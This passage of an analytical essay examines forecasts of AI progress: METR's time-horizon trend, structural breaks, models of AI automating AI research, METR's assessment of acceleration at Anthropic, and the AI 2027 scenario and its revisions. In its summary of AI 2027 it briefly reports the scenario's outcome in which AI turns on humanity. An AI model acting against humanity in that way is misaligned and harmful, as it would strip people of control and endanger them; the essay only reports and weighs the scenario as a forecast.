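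The data are especially weak for long tasks, because in the January set METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large in the 27-hour horizon would move the arrival of the 160-hour horizon by more than four months either way at the fast rate, and by more than eight at the slow rate.

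A deeper problem is that the doublings are not equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 started within that easy range in 2023 and the leading models had passed it by early 2025, so growth in those years probably looked faster than the underlying improvement. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that no measure of AI capability has equal units, so "exponential" describes the chosen scale as much as the AI. This is right, but it matters more for some uses of the trend than for others. A planner who only wants to know when AI will complete 160-hour software tasks does not need equal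 units of intelligence.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, published a trend-based forecast that can be compared with later results. As she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she started from a horizon of about five hours for the best model and predicted 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Then a model released in February scored about 12 hours, and Cotra decided her median was too low. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, close to her original median, but it comes from harder tasks than the ones her forecast was about. The best models might have scored far higher on the old set if it had contained enough long tasks to measure them, so the November figure doesn't show that her original forecast was accurate or that her second thoughts were an overreaction.

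### What keeps the line straight

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) offers a simple mechanism for the trend. Suppose a task consists of n steps, the agent fails at each with probability ε, and one failure ruins the task. The agent then has an even chance of finishing when

(1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.5, so n ≈ 0.69 / ε

An agent that fails on 1 percent of steps has about a 50 percent chance of completing a 69-step task. If its failure rate halves, it has about the same chance of completing a 138-step task. Error rates typically fall as a power of the amount of computation used in training, so if developers multiply that amount by the same factor each year, the length of task that agents can complete at those odds doubles at regular intervals.

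The mechanism is too simple, because real agents can notice a mistake and fix it, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's conference paper, gives this ability as one of the main reasons for the growth. Still, the mechanism shows why the time horizon is closer to Wright's law than to Moore's: the trend follows the calendar only while the money, chips and electricity keep growing on schedule. If computing power took twice as long to double and nothing else improved, the 9 months to a 160-hour horizon would become 18.

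Sceptics often add that any single technique eventually stops producing gains. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, argued that the fast pace came from a rapid increase in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once such training took up a sizable share of computing budgets. Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 3.6 months, which is the rate METR reported in November, so the pace had not slowed by then, though the predicted slowdown could still come in 2027.

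Advocates of long-run trends reply that a new technique tends to arrive when the old one reaches its limits. Their favourite example is computing. Steve Jurvetson's chart *120 Years of Moore's Law*, which Kodali (2021) cites in *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space*, tracks the computing power a dollar could buy, from mechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. An engineer in 1950 who knew all the limits of vacuum tubes would still have been wrong to conclude that computing would stop improving, because transistors replaced the tubes.

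That is a strong reply to anyone who predicts the end of a trend only by pointing to the limits of today's method. It also fits the hindcasts, where Farmer and Lafond forecast reasonably well without knowing anything about the engineering. But people choose technologies that kept improving when they draw 120-year charts. Coal power had generations of engineers too, yet coal cost about the same in 2013 as in 1890 after adjusting for inflation. Successive inventions have kept the trend in AI straight so far, but a forecaster who extends it has to assume that the next invention will arrive on time.

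### From tasks to work, and from work to society

Even if the trend holds, it does not follow that AI will be able to do a month of work by August 2027, for reasons METR itself gives. Its tasks are mostly software tasks with clear instructions and answers that can be checked automatically. The people it times are new to each project, so an eight-hour task is closer to what a new freelancer does in a day than to what an employee who knows the code does. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports similar exponential growth in other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use, but very different time horizons.

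Evidence from inside the AI companies was available by late 2026. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI found its agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. That would put their horizon on OpenAI's own research work at roughly two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure of 27 hours. The agents did much worse on some kinds of work, failing 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

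Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a far larger gap by requiring 80 percent success instead of 50. He estimates from other benchmarks that the best models should have had an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale in September. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for real work, about 12 minutes. The gap depends so much on the success rate because even short tasks in real work often fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as missing context. Some may be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. His evidence is enough to show that METR's hours can't be read as hours of office work. He also claims that the horizon on real work is growing much more slowly than the benchmark trend, but his data run only from June to October, a very short period for estimating a growth rate.

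Some work is hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR staff found none of the designs useful. The models still improved over a year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

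Predicting how AI's ability to do real work will affect society requires a different kind of evidence. Suppose that in August 2027 AI agents can finish half of all month-long software projects. A finance ministry would still have to find out how many firms use them, who checks the half that fail, and whether cheaper software leads firms to employ fewer programmers or to order more software. *The Customer Is the Builder* acknowledges that its trend cannot show when customers will stop buying from software companies. Even within AI research, where agents are spreading fastest, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says overall progress probably won't keep pace with the growth in code and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

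## Forecasting a break in the trend

A forecaster who expects bottlenecks to flatten the AI trend, or AI researchers to steepen it, is predicting a *regime change*, a change in the process that generates the data, after which the old trend no longer holds. Economists call this a structural break. *Forecasting with Breaks*, by Clements and Hendry, defines it as a permanent change in a model's parameters, the numbers (such as a growth rate) that a forecaster estimates from past data and then treats as fixed. If companies start adding data centres every year, the growth rate of electricity demand changes, which is a break. A cold winter is not a break, because it raises demand for a few months and leaves the growth rate as it was.

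### How a break ruins a forecast

Suppose demand in the grid planner's region grows at a steady rate until year T and at a different steady rate afterwards. On a logarithmic scale this is a line with two slopes:

yₜ = a + b₁·t before the break

yₜ = a + b₁·T + b₂·(t − T) after it

A planner who keeps extending the old line will be wrong, τ years after the break, by

(b₂ − b₁)·τ

The error on the logarithmic scale grows in a straight line, so in units of electricity it compounds. If demand stands at 100 when growth rises from 3 percent a year to 10, the planner's errors are:

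| Years after the break | Old trend | Actual demand | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 110 | 7 |
| 5 | 116 | 161 | 45 |
| 10 | 134 | 259 | 125 |

Ordinary shocks partly cancel out, as when a mild winter offsets a cold one, but the errors after a break all go in the same direction. This is why Clements and Hendry have long argued that breaks are a main cause of forecast failure in economics. A model that omits something important can still forecast well for years, as long as no break occurs.

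Noise delays the point at which the planner notices the break. Suppose annual growth has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. One year at 10 percent is then only 1.4 standard deviations above the old average, which happens by chance about one year in twelve. Four such years in a row would be very hard to attribute to chance, but by then demand is 146, compared with the 113 projected from the old trend. Using only the latest year's growth would reveal the break sooner, but it would also cause a false alarm after every cold winter.

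In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas pointed out that a policy can itself break a trend, because people change their behaviour when the rules change. A ministry that has estimated how today's payroll tax affects the number of people firms employ can't assume the estimate will hold once it taxes AI agents.

Past data are little help in predicting a break in the trend, so anyone who forecasts one needs other evidence, such as a mechanism that would change the growth rate, early signs that the change has begun, or precedents for such a change. Forecasters of an AI break have offered all three.

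### AI that does AI research

The main proposed mechanism is a feedback loop that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965, and the scenario *AI 2027* depends on it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in detail. (The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but also staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.) In this loop, AI takes over a growing share of the tasks in AI research, which in effect gives a company more researchers to find better algorithms. Those algorithms make the next AI better at research or cheaper to run, which in effect adds still more researchers. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can use improved software almost at once, while new chip factories take years to build.

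OpenAI's computing power could support an AI workforce equivalent to about 20 million human researchers. The company can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and AI agents use about 500,000 on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. Chan and colleagues say the estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and they assume that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

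But a feedback loop does not have to accelerate. Computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades. Research also gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, and the question is which effect is stronger. Chan and colleagues write the speed of software progress as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software and E is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

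A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as the software improves. This condition is usually written as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the *return to research effort*. Roughly, r is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles once.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's averages, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would by then be more than ten times as fast as at the start. If r were 0.7 instead (for example, with λ = 0.7 and β = 1), each doubling would take 23 percent longer than the last, and the same nine doublings would take about nine years.

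We can't tell from the available data which of these futures to expect. Two of the three 90 percent intervals around Ho and Whitfill's estimates include values below one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates making AI cheaper from making it more capable, and requires the returns to both to exceed one. Both central estimates do, but both 95 percent intervals include one, and the median for the lower of the two returns is below one. The equation also can't hold for long, because with Chan and colleagues' figures it implies infinitely many doublings within 19 months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that something has to slow the process before then, and say nobody knows how much progress is possible before it reaches computational and physical limits.

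All of this assumes full automation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model the present, partly automated stage by multiplying three responses: how much software improves with research effort, how much research effort rises with AI capability, and how much capability rises with better software. If the product is above one, the feedback loop can accelerate without more chips or people. They put the first response at about 1 and the third at about 6.5. For the product to reach one, each one-point gain on a standard index of AI capability must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15 percent (1/6.5). They roughly estimated the actual increase at 9 percent, based on AI engineers' reports of their own productivity. That makes the product about 0.6, so in September 2026 the loop was adding to progress but could not yet sustain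 an acceleration. They also found that the 9 percent figure had been rising.

### Waiting for experiments

The most serious objection to this mechanism is that research needs experiments as well as ideas. If a laboratory has enough chips for ten large training runs a month, a million brilliant AI researchers can still do only ten. They will choose better runs than a human team would and learn more from each, but at some point they will have to wait for chips.

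How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their measure, the *elasticity of substitution*, is how far the companies shifted from people to chips as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. Researchers can largely make up for a shortage of computing power if the elasticity is above one, but not if it is below one.

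The estimate was 2.58 in a model that counted raw computing power. It was −0.10 in a model that counted how many experiments near the size of the leading AI models a company could afford. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The loop can therefore keep accelerating under the first model but stalls under the second. Better algorithms don't prevent the stall, because they make experiments and the leading AI models more efficient by the same proportion.

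Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they had to assume that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Their result is best read as showing that the answer depends on whether small experiments are a good guide to what works in large models. Chan and colleagues reach much the same view, and add that some tasks may be hard to automate and that a large training run can take three months or more, however capable the researchers are.

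### Has the break begun?

The best public evidence that a break may be starting is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them.

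The main estimate, from Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks, is that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

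Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says it redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The reason is plausible, but an outsider would need that information to estimate r. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that METR's grounds for crediting the speed-up to AI were also redacted. Cotra had no part in the assessment and did not see the full version.

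The remaining evidence is still much better than a chief executive's remark. METR took no payment, saw data on unreleased models, and published the ways it could be wrong. The data on unreleased models matter because a one-off jump and a steeper slope look alike for a while. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the public models alone were consistent with one big jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model, and no other change of pace. He thinks that explanation fails when the unreleased models are included.

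By concentrating on one company, METR also avoided a common way of seeing a break that isn't there. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. Over this period, Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year, was becoming a larger part of the total, while OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold. A shift like this can raise the combined growth rate even if no company speeds up. In an invented example, if one firm starts at 90 and triples every year while another starts at 10 and grows tenfold every year, their total grows 3.7-fold, then 4.9-fold, then 6.9-fold.

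To judge whether a doubled pace means that the feedback loop will run away, Cotra works backwards from the doubling to how much AI must be helping. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better software, so software research must have more than doubled in speed, and perhaps tripled. If that research depends equally on labour and on experiments, and AI multiplies only the labour, the labour must grow by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Allowing for ideas having become harder to find in the meantime, she arrives at roughly ten times. Anthropic employees informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

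Cotra rightly takes this as a sign of how powerful the AI has become. But the same arithmetic is less encouraging for the loop than it first appears, because ten times the labour produced only twice the progress. On her assumptions, doubling the pace of software research again would take another fourfold increase in labour, and more if ideas get harder to find.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the finding is strong evidence that AI will *soon* do all AI research, and more moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating once it does. This distinction seems right. A doubling from extra labour rules out the view that research can't speed up at all without more chips, but experiments could still run short later, and he writes that it "still could go either way".

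Anthropic's own declaration is weaker evidence than it sounds because it, too, is a forecast of a break in the trend. The company's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI causes progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones.

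### Older breaks

Economic growth appears to have broken its trend before. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson modeled two million years of estimated world output as a few periods of steady growth. In one version of the model, output doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. Growth was therefore about 246 times as fast under farming as among hunter-gatherers, and about 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. If another transition of similar size followed, the economy would double every nine to sixteen days.

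Hanson himself said the pattern supports this only weakly. It includes only two transitions, and the figures for early output are reconstructed from guesses about population and living standards. The 6.3-year doubling time is the model's estimate for pure industry, and the real world economy has never grown at the 11 percent a year this implies. The fit is good evidence that growth can change by a factor of a hundred, which anyone who calls such a change impossible has to address. It doesn't help much in predicting when the next change will come or whether AI would cause it.

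In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a single curve to world output since 10,000 BC instead of using separate modes. His model's growth rate rises with the size of the economy, as in the software equation when λ is above β. The curve is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date, and his median estimate of that date was 2047. Roodman did not expect infinite output, but he took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth make it look.

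World economic growth slowed from about 5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 3 percent in the 2010s, whereas on a hyperbolic trend it would have risen. Historically, more people had more ideas, which made it possible to feed more people, but this loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children. AI systems that do research might restore the loop, since a company can copy them. But that argument again relies on the mechanism behind growth, and the historical curve adds little support for it.

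*Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, examined 38 trends in individual technologies and found ten sudden jumps, each equal to more than a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate. The jumps include those made by the first nuclear weapons, a superconductor from 1987 and the steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858.

Large jumps do happen, but the tally overstates how common they are, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain one. Some of the jumps also changed very little. The *Great Eastern*, a ship so far ahead of its time that nobody built a larger one for four decades, lost its owners a great deal of money. A single breakthrough that put AI three years ahead of schedule would upset many plans, but it would not speed up progress over the following three years.

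### The case for no break

The best-known case against a break is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI will change society only as fast as people and organisations can absorb it, which means over decades. A "normal" technology in their sense can still have large effects, as electricity did when it transformed industry.

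They distinguish advances in AI methods from the products that companies build with them, the adoption of those products, and the reorganisation of work that follows. Each stage has its own limits on speed. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories around them. The limits are stricter where mistakes are dangerous. Developers of self-driving cars needed experience on real roads and could gather it only as fast as safety allowed.

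Advocates of the feedback loop can reply that AI research escapes most of these limits. It is digital, its results are often quick to check, and the companies doing it are the keenest adopters of AI, so they do not have to wait for slower buyers such as hospitals. METR's finding supports this reply, at least for well-specified tasks. It does not refute the rest of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, because faster progress inside AI companies is compatible with slow change outside them. Cunningham and colleagues include this possibility in their models, where the "narrow" skills that improve algorithms can take off without the "broad" skills that raise economic output doing so. A government could therefore see a break in the benchmark trend without seeing one in its tax receipts.

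In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is far more intelligent than any human. He thinks such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that its defenders have mostly offered plausible stories. He doubts the claim because ideas get harder to find, any one slow step can hold up the whole process, and physical limits exist. He also argues that gains in computing power bring much smaller gains in performance. Chess programs, for instance, have needed exponentially more computing power for steady improvements in rating.

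His best-known evidence comes from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that it took 18 times as many researchers to keep Moore's law going in 2014 as in the early 1970s. This shows that ideas were getting harder to find. But research effort grew by only about 7 percent a year over that period, while the number of components on a chip grew by about 35 percent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the second growth rate by the first, which gives about 5 for chips, well above the threshold of one. If chips had been able to do chip research, diminishing returns alone would not have stopped an acceleration. The 5 is too high for a direct comparison with AI software, since Bloom's team counted spending on equipment as well as people. Still, whether diminishing returns would prevent an acceleration depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

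Thorstad's case is stronger when he points to bottlenecks and doubts that any acceleration could last. Cunningham and colleagues describe how a "growth spurt" could end. If software currently uses half of the chips' theoretical capacity, AI can at most double that. Once AI has used up such gains, progress depends on whatever it is less good at. Such a spurt would not be a singularity, and Thorstad could fairly say he had been right, but it could still fit several years of progress into one. That would be enough to make a seven-year budget unworkable.

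### A straight line is also a forecast

People who reject these arguments often rely on the existing trend without defending it. But "no break before 2035" is also a prediction about chips, money, electricity and research methods, and it can be wrong like any other. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by only 1.15 to 1.3 times. This was a careful forecast that the trend would barely change, and METR's central estimate was well above it.

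A sceptic who expects a trend to continue has more to defend over a longer horizon. Suppose the trend has a 3 percent chance of breaking in any year (an invented figure, since nobody has a good one for AI). Extrapolation is then an excellent bet for next year, but the chance of at least one break over fifteen years is 37 percent, and a planner who ignores it is making a strong assumption. A break could speed progress up or, if electricity or investment ran short, slow it down, so a forecast that allows only for acceleration is as lopsided as one that allows for no change.

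However, an upward-bending curve that fits the past is not enough to predict a break. Hanson's and Roodman's curves both fit the long history of world output reasonably well, yet Hanson's leads to an economy that doubles every couple of weeks and Roodman's to infinite output around 2047. Clements and Hendry (*Forecasting economic processes*, 1998) warn that when parameters change, a model's fit to past data "may be a poor guide" to how well it forecasts.

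A forecast of a break is more useful if it names something that should happen before the break. A believer in the research loop could predict, for example, that by the end of 2027 each one-point gain in AI capability will raise research productivity by more than the 15 percent that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. AI companies could measure and publish this figure. If it were still about 9 percent, the believer would have to explain why the loop had not strengthened.

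## AI 2027: one such forecast followed to late 2026

On 3 April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional AI company called OpenBrain. It predicts a break in the AI trend and, unusually for such a forecast, gives enough dates and numbers for outsiders to check it.

In the story, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. By March 2027 OpenBrain has *superhuman coders*, AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineers can, but faster and more cheaply. They speed up AI research so much that AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and becomes superintelligent around the end of the year. According to the launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, China then steals the leading American model, both countries cut corners on safety, and AI does most of the economy's work by about 2029. After that, either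 the AI turns on humanity, perhaps as early as 2030, or fewer than a hundred technology executives and American officials end up with most of the power.

### What falls without the premise

The story depends on two steps in quick succession. AI that does all of a company's coding must soon be able to do all of its research, and this automated research must then produce superintelligence within months. Without the first step, OpenBrain has excellent programming tools and little else changes in 2027. If only the first step happens, AI research becomes faster and cheaper, but there is no longer a reason to expect the automated economy, the takeover or the concentration of power, at least on the story's dates.

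Some of the predictions depend on neither step. In the story, AI becomes good at hacking as a side effect of learning to code, and the Pentagon starts to hire the leading company. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that events had closely followed some of these passages by April 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of serious security holes in operating systems and browsers, and Anthropic attributed this skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning. This is a success for the forecasters, but an ordinary continuation of the trend would have produced it too, so it is only weak evidence for the premise.

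### Why the story is faster than its writers expected

The launch post suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means about a one-in-five chance of events moving that fast or faster. Kokotajlo's median for the takeoff had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and the other writers' medians were later still. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying.

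The team later insisted, correctly, that 2027 had not been its median, and this had been public from the first day. But readers who took the title at face value had some excuse. The website called the story the writers' "best guess" and gave predictive accuracy as its goal, and the note explaining that their medians were later than 2027 was not added until 22 November 2025.

The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, which may also have made it too fast. Suppose a story has five stages, and each has a 60 percent chance of taking 3 months and a 40 percent chance of taking 12 (these numbers are invented). A writer who picks the most likely length for each stage gets a total of 15 months. But all five stages go that quickly only 8 percent of the time (0.6⁵). The most likely total is 33 months, with two of the five stages slow.

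A scenario given a one-in-five chance is hard to refute. If superintelligence arrives in 2031, the writers can say they never thought 2027 was likely, and if it arrives in 2027, something they thought unlikely has happened. It is more useful to test their median forecasts, which came partly from a model.

### The model and its critics

The April 2025 model had two versions, both of which estimated when superhuman coders would arrive. The first extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon to the level such a coder would need. The second estimated when AI would reach top scores on a benchmark of AI research tasks, then added time for the gaps between the benchmark and real engineering work. Each forecaster supplied a range for every input, and the model repeatedly drew values from those ranges to produce a spread of dates.

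The two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he put some weight on the model being wrong.

FutureSearch, a forecasting group whose members co-wrote the timeline forecast, adapted the same models and arrived at 2032. FutureSearch (2025) later wrote that it had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did, because of bottlenecks in research, commercial pressures on the AI companies, and government intervention. The disagreement is hard to interpret because some of the other forecasters assumed that no government would intervene, so the two groups were partly answering different questions.

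On 19 June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Much of it concerns the growth of the time horizon, which in many of the simulations was faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. titotal argued that a model needs a strong theoretical justification or a good fit to existing data before anyone acts on it, and that this model had neither.

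A simple example shows how much the shape matters. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last. Then n doublings take

6 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 60 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

However large n gets, the total never exceeds 60 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite within five years. These are the waiting times for different starting points and targets, with ten working years taken as 20,000 hours:

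| Growth in time horizon | Steady six-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 hour to 160 hours | 44 months | 32 months |
| From 1 hour to ten working years | 86 months | 47 months |
| From 1 minute to ten working years | 121 months | 53 months |

Starting from one minute instead of one hour delays the result by almost three years if the doublings are steady, but by six months on the accelerating curve. A forecaster who assumes the accelerating curve has therefore largely determined the date before considering how capable today's AI is.

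One reason to expect some acceleration is that if AI ever becomes as good as people at projects of any length, its time horizon will be infinite, which steady doubling can never produce. But the date depends on when the acceleration starts and how sharp it is, and this argument doesn't establish either.

The forecasters accepted several of titotal's points. They agreed that a graph they had posted on social media did not show a typical run of the model, and they dropped one of their arguments for the accelerating curve. They still thought theirs was the least bad model available. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033. AI Futures Project attributed the change partly to corrections to the model.

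Other readers disagreed about what to do with a model this flawed. *The practical value of flawed models*, whose author had set the curve's probability to about zero when trying out the code, concedes that the curve underpins the forecast but defends using imperfect models. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* objects that titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data. Both points are fair, but titotal's strongest complaint was about people basing life decisions on the model, and even the best available model can be too rough for that.

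A year later, the forecasters more or less conceded the point about the curve. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that their time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". They said it was unclear what time horizon a fully automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people who disagreed about the acceleration could get vastly different dates.

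### Later, then earlier again

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its April model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full coding automation three to five years later. The forecasters said they based their own views partly on the model and partly on judgement. By January Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032, so both had moved towards the dissenters at FutureSearch.

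On 2 April 2026 the forecasts moved about a year and a half earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave Kokotajlo's new median as the middle of 2028. METR had revised its tasks, new models had done well on them, and the forecasters now thought the time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo, impressed by Anthropic's Opus 4.6, also lowered the time horizon he thought a fully automated coder would need from three years to one (at 80 percent reliability). At four months per doubling, that change alone makes his forecast about six months earlier. FutureSearch's forecast moved only from 2032 to 2031.

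The August 2026 update barely changed the dates but added new methods. The forecasters' favourite used *coding uplift*, the number of times faster that engineers at AI companies work because of AI. It assumes that uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds, doubles at regular intervals. The time until full automation is then

D × log₂((U* − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

where D is the doubling time, U₀ is today's uplift and U* is the uplift at full automation. Kokotajlo's estimates were 5 months, 2 and 20, which give

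5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

or May 2028. But nobody knew today's uplift. Anthropic's staff had put it at about 4 in an April survey, while Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from a study by METR, as roughly the lowest plausible figure. If the other inputs stay the same, an uplift of 4 gives September 2027 and an uplift of 1.04 gives the spring of 2030. A disagreement about how useful AI is *now* thus moves the date by more than two and a half years.

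Kokotajlo was struck that this method, the time horizon method and a third method based on AI companies' revenue all gave nearly the same date. The agreement would be more striking if different people had chosen the inputs, but he chose them for all three. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but acknowledged that they might have been biased towards their existing views.

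On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the takeoff would probably happen in 2027 after all. From METR's figures they calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7 times (80 percent of a gain of 0.9 is about 0.7), which they put at five months ahead of the original story. All of them now expected a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI and fire all its human researchers than have the best researchers in the world working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

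Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4 percent. They looked for the fault in the model but reached no firm conclusion. One of their new estimates still uses the old model but keeps only the simulations that match METR's finding. In half of those, the superhuman AI researcher arrives by February 2027. But they are rare, extreme runs of a model that had just been badly wrong about the present, so they are a poor guide to the following year. Simpler extrapolations, which gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028, deserve more weight.

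Kokotajlo's medians since the story came out are hard to compare because the event keeps changing:

| Date of forecast | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI matches top experts at virtually everything | 2028 |
| August 2025 | Same | End of 2029 |
| January 2026 | Same | December 2030 |
| January 2026 | AI can replace all of a company's software engineers | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Same | Mid-2028 |
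| August 2026 | AI can replace all of a company's AI researchers | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Same | 2027 |

Outsiders thought the November revision went too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with its direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) pointed out that METR studied only the story's first step, the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take longer mostly doubt the second step, for example because AI would still need data from other fields, so METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds.

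Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power used for experiments, and a company has good reason to give its researchers more of the latter as they become more productive. Tadepalli had earlier assumed that AI made each researcher work seven times as fast, in order to explain METR's figures by AI's help alone. On that assumption, Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI surveyed its own researchers, the median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, which Tadepalli converts to a speed-up of about 1.3. The survey covers a different company, but it is a good reason to distrust the sevenfold figure.

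### Who graded it, and on what

Lifland and Kokotajlo assessed their own forecast in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published on 12 February 2026. For each numerical prediction, they compared actual progress with the progress predicted by that point. They put overall progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace and judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule.

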